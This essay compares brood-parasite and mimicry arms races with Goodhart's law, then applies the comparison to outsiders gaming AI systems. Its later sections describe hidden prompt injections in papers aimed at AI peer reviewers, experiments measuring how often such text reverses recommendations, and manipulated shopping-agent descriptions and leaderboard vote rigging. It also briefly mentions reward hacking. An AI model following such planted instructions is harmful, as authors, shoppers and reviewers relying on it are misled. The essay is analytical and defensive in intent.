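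*Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color* (Lahti, 2008) reports that the eggs on both islands had become a more intense blue-green than those of the source populations. Of the two African populations, the one in the sunnier climate also had more intensely coloured eggs. The change may therefore be more than a decay of the signatures. Lahti suggests that without a mimic to evade, the eggs could adapt to sunlight. If so, variety has a drawback, because some females with distinctive eggs lay colours that give the embryo less protection.

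In *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, Lahti (2006) also asked whether the island weavers had lost the ability to recognise foreign eggs. They could reject fewer foreign eggs without having lost it, because such eggs are harder to spot when all females lay similar ones and a female's own eggs vary. Lahti therefore tested how weavers responded to eggs that differed from their own by known amounts. He carried South African eggs to Mauritius and painted some eggs on Hispaniola in colours that no longer occurred there. The island birds rejected fewer foreign eggs overall than the African birds, but were about as good at recognising them once Lahti accounted for the changes in the island birds' own eggs.

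The ability to recognise a foreign egg may persist because it does little harm when there is nothing to reject. Similarly, *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* found that in a cuckoo host introduced to Hawaii, the variation in egg colour had changed but the birds' tendency to reject eggs had not.

### Rejecting the chick instead of the egg

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, seldom remove a foreign egg. They threw out only 10.6% of model eggs that looked unlike their own, according to *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*. But after a cuckoo chick hatches and pushes out their young, the fairy-wrens sometimes abandon it and start again.

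How often fairy-wrens abandon a cuckoo chick depends on the species of cuckoo. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) found that they abandoned 40% of nests with a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specialises on them, and every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which only occasionally lays in their nests. The fairy-wrens never deserted their own broods.

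Both kinds of cuckoo chick were alone in the nest, so even if fairy-wrens are suspicious of any lone chick, they must also have responded to something that differed between the two, such as their appearance or calls. The specialist's calls resemble those of a fairy-wren chick, and Langmore and colleagues suggest that desertion by hosts led to this kind of mimicry.

By the time superb fairy-wrens desert a cuckoo chick, it has already destroyed their brood. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (Langmore and Kilner, 2010) argues that fairy-wrens rely on this late defence because the specialist cuckoo usually gets past the defences they use earlier in the breeding attempt, when they would lose less.

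Some other Australian hosts, of the genus *Gerygone*, pick up the living cuckoo chick and throw it out rather than abandon the nest, as Grim describes. This saves the parents from building another nest, and could save some of their brood if they act before the chick has pushed everything out.

Chicks can also vary in appearance, as eggs do. In New Caledonia, the host of the shining bronze-cuckoo has both bright and dark chicks, but the cuckoo has only bright ones. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* found that some of the cuckoo chick's features, especially its white down, make it look more like both kinds of host chick. A mimic that can't produce every pattern can sometimes use a compromise, if hosts tolerate a rough match.

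### How one cuckoo becomes two

*What's that in my nest?* (Langmore, Grealy and colleagues, 2024) explains how imitating a host's chicks could produce new species. Some cuckoos begin to use a new host, which rejects the chicks that look least like its own. Over generations, their chicks come to resemble the new host's, while those of the other cuckoos still resemble the old host's. If each group mates mainly within itself, the two can eventually become separate species.

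The team looked for evidence of this in bronze-cuckoos, combining two decades of fieldwork with DNA from museum specimens. They had found a way to extract and sequence DNA from the shells of old eggs, according to the University of Cambridge. *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation in brood-parasitic cuckoos* reports that bronze-cuckoos with different hosts differ genetically and in the appearance of their chicks, even where they live in the same area. The adults also differ slightly in plumage and calls, which helps birds that specialise on the same host find each other, according to Scimex's *Coevolution a driving force behind biodiversity on Earth*.

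Specialisation doesn't always produce new species. Common cuckoos in Europe lay about 16 types of egg that match different hosts, as *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* describes, but they remain one species. This may be because of how they inherit egg types. If a female's egg type comes only from her mother, she can mate with a male raised by any host and her daughters will still lay the right eggs. A chick's appearance, however, probably depends on both parents, so the young of a mixed pair might resemble neither host's chicks. That would favour cuckoos that mate with their own kind. The same study found no specialisation between two neighbouring reed warbler species, so a cuckoo can sometimes use two similar hosts with one range of eggs.

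The bronze-cuckoo team also compared cuckoos more broadly and found that the lineages most harmful to their hosts formed new species faster than less harmful cuckoos and non-parasitic relatives. This is consistent with strong host defences driving speciation, although harmful cuckoos may differ from other species in other ways that matter. In an earlier analysis, however, Medina and Langmore (2015) found that coevolution in brood-parasitic birds was linked with differences in appearance but not with speciation. The evidence that coevolution drives speciation is therefore stronger for bronze-cuckoos, where the researchers could examine the intermediate steps, than for brood parasites in general.

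### Can a warning signal escape its mimics?

A wasp benefits when predators can tell it from harmless flies. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009), in *Warning signals evolve to disengage Batesian mimics*, propose that dangerous animals evolved conspicuous warning signals, such as bright colours, to avoid being mistaken for edible prey. The usual explanation is that these signals evolved because predators readily notice and avoid them.

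The model lets harmless and dangerous prey evolve together, with signals that are easier or harder for predators to detect. Harmless prey benefit from looking like dangerous prey, which benefit from looking different. There are usually far more ways to stand out from a background than to match it. On a green leaf, only a few shades of green hide an insect, while red, yellow, white and black all make it visible. An animal that evolves away from its mimics is therefore likely to become conspicuous. In the model, the most dangerous prey became the most conspicuous, although dangerous prey sometimes evolved inconspicuous differences instead.

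Predators' learning can push the signal further in the same direction. A predator that has learned to eat dull prey and avoid slightly brighter prey may avoid even brighter prey more strongly, because they look less like the edible kind. Psychologists call this peak shift, and Franks and colleagues found it was a major factor in establishing conspicuous signals.

There is little field evidence that warning signals continue to evolve away from their mimics. Sheikh (2023), in *Butterfly mimicry rings run in circles*, contrasts this chase-away hypothesis with the view that mimics evolve towards their models faster than the models can escape. Many observations of natural mimicry support the second view. A dangerous animal with an unfamiliar pattern loses the protection of a warning that predators already know. Suppose predators attack 10% of the animals that carry a warning weakened by mimics,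 but 30% of those with an unfamiliar pattern. The first animals to look different would be attacked three times as often, even though a new pattern might help the whole species once predators had learned it.

*Coevolutionary arms races in Batesian mimicry?* (2018) notes that models should be under the strongest pressure to evolve away from their mimics when the mimics do them a lot of harm. In the simulation that treated the number of models and the proportion of mimics separately, mimics often did their models no harm, which would leave the models under little pressure to change.

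A prinia can change her signature more safely than a wasp or a bee can, because she is the one who has to recognise it. If she lays an unusual egg, she can learn what it looks like from her own clutch. A wasp with unusual colours has to be recognised by birds that have never seen them, and a female bee with an unusual scent has to be recognised by males that may not be looking for it. This could explain why the best evidence for chase-away evolution comes from eggs.

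### Races seen and races inferred

Researchers have rarely followed both sides of an arms race over time. Even the good examples of rapid change in Batesian mimics, the kingsnakes in North Carolina and the swallowtail in *Rapid evolution of a Batesian mimicry trait in a butterfly*, show no response from the model. For most of the outcomes here, biologists have reconstructed the race from differences between living populations or species.

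| Outcome | Example | Main evidence | Have researchers observed both sides changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals that are harder to forge | Prinia egg colours | Eggs from different decades | Yes |
| Defence at a later stage | Fairy-wrens that desert cuckoo chicks | Responses to two living cuckoo species | No |
| Signals that move away from mimics | Complexity of prinia eggs | Eggs from different decades | Probably, but the host's change is less certain |
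| Signals that move away from mimics | Warning colours | A mathematical model | No |
| Specialised mimics | Bronze-cuckoos | DNA and comparisons of living cuckoos | No |
| No visible response | Dunnocks that accept cuckoo eggs | Experiments with model eggs | No |

Chinese and Korean parrotbills illustrate how biologists infer a past arms race. Two species that cuckoos parasitize lay both blue and white eggs, while their closest relatives lay only blue ones. *Coevolution in Action* reports that one of the two lays only blue eggs in Taiwan, where there are no cuckoos. White eggs therefore probably evolved as a defense against blue cuckoo eggs. The inference is reasonable, but nobody saw white eggs spread, and the populations may differ in other ways.

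The ability to reject eggs is weaker evidence of a past race with another species. Birds of the same species sometimes lay in each other's nests, and a host that learned to remove those eggs would also remove some cuckoo eggs. Samas, Hauber and colleagues examined this possibility in *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* (2014), using experiments and controls at 1,057 nests of two thrush species.

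Repeated observations can also mislead. Experiments on Hispaniola between 1974 and 1982 suggested that village weavers rejected few foreign eggs, while experiments in 1998 found a high rejection rate. *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008) recounts that a new parasite, the shiny cowbird, had reached the island in the 1970s. The two teams had used different methods, and Lahti's results suggest that the birds had been able to recognise foreign eggs all along, but that how often they rejected them depended on how different the experimental eggs were from their own. This explanation is simpler than the one the experiments had seemed to support, that the cowbirds had revived an old defence within 16 years.

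Sometimes an arms race produces little visible change. *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* estimated that bramblings would reject the best possible cuckoo egg 51% of the time in recent clutches and 47% of the time in clutches from 1881–1940. The variety of their eggs had given bramblings similar protection for roughly a century. The race could have reached a balance, or it could have been moving too slowly for a century of eggs to show a change.

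A successful defence can even hide the arms race from researchers. If hosts remove nearly every foreign egg before researchers visit the nest, the species may appear never to have had a parasite. Spottiswoode and Stevens give this as one reason it would be hard to find a prinia population that had truly escaped parasitism, which is the comparison their study most needed.

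## Is hijacking by outsiders a case of Goodhart's law?

Mimicry resembles Goodhart's law, because relying on a signal can make it less reliable. Birds that avoid striped insects help harmless striped flies survive, and as those flies multiply, stripes become a less reliable sign of a sting. But the usual examples of the law involve insiders, such as teachers who drill pupils for the tests that officials use to judge schools. The flies are outsiders, because birds' aversion to stripes evolved because of stinging insects.

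### Regulators, agents and proxies

John and colleagues propose a single explanation for failures of this kind in governments, companies, brains and ecosystems. Their first example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared an outbreak of plague offered a reward for every dead rat, and later for every tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some people farmed rats for the reward.

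In the paper's terms, the government was a regulator. Its goal was to reduce the number of rats, but it couldn't easily count them, so it rewarded agents (the rat catchers) according to a proxy (the number of tails). The same terms apply where nobody intends anything. When female birds prefer red males, the females are the regulator, the males are the agents and redness is the proxy. The females' "goal" is healthy offspring, in the sense that selection has favoured females that produce them.

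A proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when agents gain or lose according to the proxy and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal equally well. Biologists often regard red coloration from pigments called carotenoids as a reliable sign of a male's health. But some male fish have evolved the ability to make other red pigments, which may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make their pigment look more colourful. Females can't always tell the difference. If redder males get more mates, selection favours whatever makes a male redder, even if the males aren't trying to deceive anyone.

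John and colleagues use "failure" to mean that the proxy diverges from the goal, perhaps only partially. Selection on the regulator helps limit this divergence. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, and a female that keeps choosing unhealthy males leaves fewer descendants.

### The proxy treadmill

When agents game a proxy, the regulator may revise it, and the agents then find a way to game the revised version. Dakota McCoy (one of the paper's four authors) and David Haig named this cycle the proxy treadmill in 2020. In their example, from early pregnancy in primates and horses, the mother's body originally used luteinizing hormone as a sign of whether an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it, chorionic gonadotropin, which improved their chances of survival.

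John and colleagues list three signs of a treadmill: instability, escalation and elaboration. Instability means that the two sides don't settle into a lasting balance, because each new trick leads to a new defence. Escalation means that the same signal is produced in larger amounts. Embryos now produce huge amounts of the hormone, which mothers' bodies have come to require. Elaboration means that the signal itself changes. For example, mutations have altered the embryo's hormone so that it stays in the mother's blood for longer.

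The embryo copies a signal's chemistry, as an orchid does. But the embryo is what the mother's body was assessing, and it shares half her genes, so it isn't an outsider.

John and colleagues distinguish the treadmill from other evolutionary arms races, which need not involve a signal. Foxes and rabbits, for example, can both evolve to run faster without either having to interpret a signal. Most of the contest between a mimic and its victim depends on a signal, so this distinction doesn't exclude mimicry, but it does exclude some of the counter-defences that go with it, such as the cowbird's thick eggshell, which protects the egg even from hosts that recognise it.

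Prinias and cuckoo finches show two of the three signs. Their egg colours keep changing, which is instability, and their markings are becoming more complex, which is elaboration. Escalation fits less well, because a prinia doesn't demand ever more blue or ever more red. Unlike the mother of an embryo, she can also change what the mimic has to copy.

A gamed proxy can persist because whoever abandons it first does badly. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, other universities didn't follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. A wasp with unfamiliar colours faces a similar problem, because predators haven't learned to avoid it.

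### A warning that survives cheating

The paper appeared with 20 commentaries and a reply. In one commentary, Nonacs offered warning colours as a better ecological example than some of the paper's own. Harmless species imitate these colours easily and often, yet predators rarely stop heeding them. Nonacs attributed this to the extreme harm a predator can suffer if it mistakes a genuine warning for a false one. The break-even formula for attacking possible mimics rests on the same asymmetry.

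The example shows that a gamed proxy can become less accurate and still be worth following. Stripes can be worth heeding even when they are a poor guide to which insects sting. Paying for rat tails, by contrast, was worse than useless once people were farming rats, and the officials could end the programme without taking a risk comparable to being stung.

John and colleagues suggest that a failed proxy may stay in use because the regulator is under too little pressure to replace it. Predators, by contrast, may keep heeding warning colours because they are under strong selection, which favours those that respect even an unreliable warning. A bird that tests whether an insect is really dangerous may be stung, and the paper allows for such cases by noting that a poor proxy can be worth using when better information is hard to get.

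### Outsiders and "open" failure

None of this settles whether the harmless fly is gaming the proxy in the same sense as the rat catcher. Another commentator, Watve (2024), proposed the term "proxy exploitation" in *Proxy failure in academia* for cases in which an outside party profits from the proxies that people in a field use. Watve's example is scientific publishing. Universities judge researchers partly by the prestige of the journals they publish in, so commercial publishers can charge authors more to publish in a prestigious journal while contributing little to science.

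In their reply, John and colleagues accept the term "proxy exploitation" and apply it to harmless species that copy a warning. A hoverfly, for example, is protected only if birds take it for a wasp. The publisher, by contrast, doesn't pretend to be a good researcher. It is more like the eavesdropping bat, which profits from frogs' calls without imitating them. The term therefore covers both profiting from a signal and counterfeiting it, but only counterfeiting is hijacking.

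The reply also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In closed failure, a proxy gets worse because someone is optimising for it, as in Hanoi. In open failure, the proxy doesn't serve the goal for some other reason, such as being a poor measure from the start. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help when the failure is open but tends to make closed failure worse. John and colleagues originally wrote only about closed failure. They now class Watve's publishers as open failure, because the harm doesn't come from researchers' own pursuit of prestige, and in the same passage they introduce mimicry as another case of exploitation.

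Closed failure doesn't even require a second party. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, adopts the term "proxy failure" and discusses a simple example with two valuable things, such as happiness and beauty. Limited resources mean that x units of happiness and y units of beauty are possible only if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Suppose a planner starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, a total of 6. If the planner can measure only happiness and maximises that proxy, happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. The total falls without anyone cheating, because the planner has moved resources away from what the proxy leaves out.

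### Is mimicry open or closed?

Mimicry resembles open failure because the mimic comes from outside the exchange that the signal serves, but it also resembles closed failure because the receiver's own response selects for the mimic.

A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an area has 100 wasps and 100 flies, and 10 of the flies have stripes. A striped insect is a wasp 91% of the time. In each generation, birds eat half of the plain flies but only a tenth of the striped ones. The survivors' offspring look like them and bring the number of flies back to 100. If the number of wasps stays the same, about 68 of the flies have stripes after five generations, and a striped insect is a wasp only 60% of the time. If the birds had ignored stripes and eaten the same share of both kinds of fly, a striped insect would still be a wasp 91% of the time.

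Stripes became a worse proxy because birds relied on them, so this is closed failure by John and colleagues' definition. Real birds would probably attack striped insects more often as mimics became common, which would slow the process but not change its cause.

Relying more on stripes would also make the problem worse, as relying more on a proxy does in closed failure. If birds avoided even faintly striped insects, they would protect poor mimics as well as good ones, and more of the flies would evolve some kind of stripe. Yet each bird may do best to be cautious, since its own choices barely affect how many mimics the next generation of birds will meet.

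Mimicry can also begin as an open failure and become a closed one. If traces of alkenes in an ancestral orchid's wax happened to attract a male bee, his mistake was an open failure, because bees' preferences hadn't shaped the scent. Once males making this mistake carried pollen between flowers, plants with a more attractive mixture left more offspring, so the bees' preferences began to improve the copy. If Grim is right that common descent explains why the white eggs of parasitic finches resemble those of their hosts, the finches' eggs never went through this second stage.

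For a cuckoo chick, the answer also depends on which proxy is failing. Its begging shows fairly accurately when it needs food, but the host parents make a more basic mistake by treating a chick in their nest as their own. Nonacs made a related point that fathers generally have no reliable mark by which to recognise their young. A chick with such a mark might get more care if the male at the nest were its father, but he might kill it if he weren't. John and colleagues reply that the absence of a proxy isn't a proxy failure. But parents do use location as a rough proxy for kinship, and the cuckoo exploits this.

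In their reply, John and colleagues link two questions that are better treated separately: whether relying on the proxy causes the distortion, and whether the party responsible is an outsider.

| Proxy | Who distorts or exploits it | Insider or outsider? | Does reliance on the proxy cause the distortion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat tails in Hanoi | Rat catchers | Insider | Yes |
| Hormone in early pregnancy | Embryos | Insider | Yes |
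| Warning stripes | Harmless flies | Outsider | Yes |
| Scent of a female bee | Orchids | Outsider | Probably not at first, but yes later |
| White finch eggs, on Grim's account | Parasitic finches | Outsider | No |
| Journal prestige | Publishers | Outsider | No, according to John and colleagues |

Arguably, the fly is an insider, because John and colleagues define an agent as whatever is the target of regulation, and birds do sort flies by their stripes. Their original paper includes a similar case, weeds that have evolved to resemble crops, and attributes it to "proxy divergence" rather than exploitation. But under this definition, anything becomes an insider once a receiver mistakes it for the real thing, which hides a difference between the cases. In Hanoi, the catchers changed their behavior, so a tail no longer meant one rat fewer. In the calculation, the wasps haven't changed, and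 a wasp's stripes still indicate a sting. Stripes have become a less accurate proxy only because other insects now have them too.

### Is an unintending mimic an adversary?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide failures into four types:

- In regressional failure, choosing the highest scores on an imperfect proxy also selects for errors in the proxy, so the results are predictably worse than the scores suggest.
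- In extremal failure, selection pushes the proxy to unusual values at which its normal relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- In causal failure, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
- In adversarial failure, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the link.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional type with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available probably isn't the best player.

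A mimic can arguably be called adversarial, because the definition doesn't require the agent to belong to the system or to intend harm. Manheim and Garrabrant also count evolution as selection pressure. If we can say that a peahen has a goal, we can equally say that a hoverfly has the goal of not being eaten.

One of their formulas describes mimicry rather well. Let the regulator's metric be its goal plus an error, and let the agent's metric be the agent's own goal multiplied by the same error:

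regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

If X is random and averages zero, the agent's metric is uncorrelated with its goal across all cases. But when the regulator selects the cases that score highest on its own metric, X is mostly positive among them, and the agent's metric and goal tend to rise together. The agent has chosen a metric that works only because the regulator later selects cases this way. Similarly, extra alkenes do little for an orchid's pollination unless male bees choose flowers by their scent.

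Manheim also argued that no category for outsiders could be fundamental, because failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. He made this argument in a comment on *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an essay about an earlier version of the four types. For a bird, mimicry does resemble an ordinary statistical problem, because the bird learned a rule when mimics were rare and now applies it where they are common.

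The first argument for a separate category is that a hoverfly doesn't fit either main version of the adversarial type. In the version that the formula illustrates, agents choose their metric "knowing the choice of regulator metric". In the other, the regulator deliberately offers an incentive, and agents respond in ways it didn't foresee. A hoverfly knows nothing about birds' habits, and no bird has offered it a reward.

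Later authors have tended to read the adversarial type even more narrowly. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversaries who "attempt to game the chosen proxy". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the adversary is an insider, the AI system being trained on the proxy. The paper predicts such behaviour only from systems more capable than those in its experiments, whereas a fly can exploit a proxy without any understanding.

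Manheim's follow-up, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), introduces a looser fit, "accidental steering", in which several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Accidental steering doesn't require hostility, so it could include a hoverfly's mimicry. But it would also include changes that benefit nobody, and it leaves out the feedback by which the victim's response improves the copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says more generally that over-optimisation doesn't neatly capture every risk that arises among several agents.

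*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also argues that the adversarial type is too broad and tries to subdivide it. But its subdivisions all start from someone who has to delegate a task to an agent with different goals. That fits a government and its rat catchers, but not a bird and a fly, because the bird hasn't delegated anything to the fly.

Mimics' lack of intention is a weak reason to put them in a new category. An embryo doesn't intend to deceive its mother either, and requiring intention would exclude most of the biological examples that John and colleagues use. The adversarial type, in its broad sense, therefore already covers mimics, and hijacking is a case of Goodhart's law wherever the receiver's response has favoured the copy.

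Treating outsiders as a distinct subtype would still be useful, because they affect genuine senders differently than cheating insiders do. When some male fish attract females with pigments that are easier to obtain, the other males compete with them for the same mates and benefit from doing the same, so the original senders become less reliable. But if flies copy wasps and birds start to attack striped insects more often, wasps have more reason to keep their stings and, if birds can learn a new pattern, to look less like the flies.

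## Which AI proxies do outsiders exploit?

An AI system can't directly check whether a paper is sound, a product is good or a news story is true. It relies on text that usually accompanies those qualities, and other people write most of that text. An outsider, meaning someone who neither trains nor operates the system, can therefore influence what it scores highly, chooses or repeats, and gain from the result.

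This differs from the more familiar problem of an AI system that games its own reward, where training favours whatever scores well on a flawed measure, so the system exploits the flaw. When a shopping agent chooses a product because the seller wrote the description to attract it, the seller gains and the shopper may lose, but the agent gains nothing. Theorists have formally modelled people who alter their features to get a better result from a classifier, but the cases below come from experiments and from outsiders who were caught.

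| Imitator | Receiver | Signal the receiver relies on | What the imitator supplies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a paper | AI system reviewing it | The reviewer's instructions | Instructions hidden in the paper | Real papers, with effects measured in experiments |
| Author of a paper | AI system reviewing it | Wording typical of good research | The same research, reworded | Experiments |
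| Seller | AI shopping agent | Product description | A description written to attract the agent | Simulated purchases |
| Supporter of an AI model | Public leaderboard | Votes by users who compared two answers | Votes cast to move one AI model | Simulations and past votes |
| Publisher of web pages | AI model in training | Ordinary text | Planted documents | Experiments |
| Propaganda network | Chatbot | News from independent sites | Copied stories on many linked sites | Real sites, with disputed effects |

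Authors are outsiders to the AI system but not to peer review, which exists to judge them. An author who makes a paper sound better than it is resembles a chick that begs too hard. Hiding instructions in the paper for a reviewer's chatbot is closer to an orchid's imitation of a female bee's scent, because the author counterfeits a signal between two others, the reviewer's request to the chatbot. Unlike the male bee that the orchid deceives, the chatbot loses nothing itself, and the people who rely on its review bear the loss.

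### Hidden instructions in papers

Many reviewers now use chatbots. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that AI assisted with at least 15.8% of the reviews for one machine learning conference in 2024. If a reviewer uploads a paper containing white or microscopic text, the chatbot reads words that the reviewer can't see. In this form of prompt injection, the chatbot may follow the hidden words as if they were the reviewer's own.

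In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions of this kind in papers they had posted online. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 cases on the preprint server arXiv. In ten, the researchers asked only for a positive review, in three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and in two for both. In the other three, they outlined the whole review, including the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to admit.

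Lin found no papers with hidden text on four other preprint servers or in published journals, but considers 18 a lower bound. Authors could hide text while a paper was under review and delete it before publication, and a search of public papers would miss those cases.

Some authors said their instructions were a trap for reviewers who broke a ban on AI. Lin replies that a harmless instruction would have been enough to expose the use of a chatbot, whereas all of these favoured the author. Many were also nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another.

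By late 2026 the practice had reached a published journal article. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained instructions to write a positive review. The article had appeared in October, and a marketing professor drew attention to it on LinkedIn (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). Evidently nobody had removed the text during review or copy-editing, but that doesn't show that an AI system reviewed the paper or that the instructions helped it.

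Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, in which the hidden text was tiny and matched the colour of a graph. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it in the preprint but not in the journal version, which is the pattern Lin warned about. Techdirt's *prompt injection* page covers the same trick in court, where a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in filings and continued to do so after being caught.

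### Do the instructions work?

In experiments, text hidden in a paper often sways AI peer reviewers. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, older AI models on versions of one urology paper, most of which contained deliberate flaws. Hidden praise raised the share of reviews that recommended acceptance from zero to nearly 100%. It also lowered the share of reviews that found every flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%.

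In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models available in mid-2025 on 180 real medical papers. They first asked each model whether to accept or reject each paper. Then they hid an instruction in the paper to give the opposite answer and asked again. In a third round, they told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the paper and report any they found.

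| AI model | Recommendations reversed | Reversed despite the warning | Papers in which it noticed the text after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

An AI model could notice the hidden text and still be swayed by it. Overall, the text reversed 84.4% of recommendations without the warning and 76.8% with it. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warnings don't meaningfully help.

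However, the overall figures mostly measure attempts to get papers rejected, which authors wouldn't make. The AI models had initially accepted the papers in 643 of the 720 cases, so the hidden text was usually an instruction to reject. It was an instruction to accept in only 77 cases, and it succeeded in 58 of these (75%) without the warning and in 31 (40%) with it. The warning therefore nearly halved the success rate for the change authors would want. Even these success rates may be too high, because the team never repeated a review without hidden text, and some of the rejected papers might have been accepted on a second try.

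Hidden instructions to praise a paper also can't raise acceptance rates much when AI reviewers already accept most papers. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden instruction from a real preprint and couldn't show that it worked. The AI model still included negative points despite being told to omit them, and it rated the paper very highly even without the instruction. In Lin's tests, hidden text had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

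Newer AI models still follow some hidden instructions. Before a 2026 conference, its organisers found that most leading AI models complied more than 80% of the time with a hidden request to include certain phrases in a review. Authors who use hidden instructions to get a better review may succeed less often, because reversing a verdict departs further from the reviewer's wishes than adding a phrase does. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable while others are considerably more resistant.

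### Rewording the same research

If an AI reviewer responds to style, authors can exploit it without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording only the abstract raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with one AI model and 0.88 with another. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original review had recommended rejection. It didn't require knowing which AI model would review the paper.

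Wang and colleagues describe a study that kept the evidence fixed and repeatedly revised the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points, and some criticisms became milder or disappeared even though the weaknesses remained. In another study they cite, rewriting raised scores by only 0.45 points.

Clearer writing deserves some credit, so a higher score after rewording doesn't prove manipulation. The flaws that AI reviewers miss are more telling. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made 391 edits to 133 accepted papers, each breaking the link between a paper's claims and its evidence. These edits changed the AI reviewers' scores no more than superficial edits did. A reviewer that responds to phrasing but not to broken reasoning is using style as a proxy for quality, and style is easy to copy.

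### How conferences responded

In 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found hidden instructions in a handful of papers they had already accepted. They declared the practice scientific misconduct but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics* page. Reviewers that year weren't allowed to write reviews with AI, but the organisers didn't accept this as an excuse for hiding instructions. They compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is forbidden even though reviewers aren't allowed to accept one.

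In 2026, ICML's organisers used hidden text themselves. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. A person would almost never use the same pair by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers checked each case by hand and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

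The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the true number of violations was probably higher, because the method mainly catches people who upload the paper and paste the answer, and it was publicly known for most of the review period.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did the same later that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, first rejected a paper because he mistakenly thought its authors had planted the instructions. He withdrew the rejection, a false negative, after he found similar text in a second paper.

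### Shopping agents and search

Some AI agents now choose products on a shopper's behalf, which gives sellers a reason to write for the agent as well as the shopper. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes the agents' choices as systematic and exploitable, and sets out an experiment to measure how far a seller could shift them. In 200 trials, an agent chooses from a simulated page of eight products. A second AI model then sees the page and each product's share of the purchases, and rewrites one product's description to appeal to the agent. It isn't allowed to invent features. The agent then repeats the trials with the new description.

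Only the description changes, apart from the random order of products on the page, so researchers can attribute a clear shift in purchases to the wording. A shift wouldn't by itself show that shoppers lose, because a better description might help the agent find what the shopper wants, as a clearer abstract might help a reviewer. To measure harm, researchers would also have to compare the agent's purchases with what informed shoppers would have chosen.

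Outsiders can exploit web search in a similar way. Lin reports that in March 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan demonstrated that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants soon began to hide text in their CVs to gain an advantage in automated screening, but Lin gives no figures for how many succeeded.

### Votes on AI leaderboards

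Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by combining users' votes. Each user sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A vote is useful if the voter has honestly compared the answers, but someone who wants to promote a particular model can cast votes that look the same and don't reflect any comparison.

The anonymity is meant to prevent this, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could identify which AI model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of the site, about a thousand votes were then enough to change the ranking.

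Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that only hundreds of rigged votes could raise an AI model's rank. They tested this by adding rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Any given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, but votes on its rivals also affect its rank.

So few votes can matter because the AI models are often nearly tied. In the Elo rating system, which was devised for chess, an AI model rated d points above its opponent should win a comparison with probability

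1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

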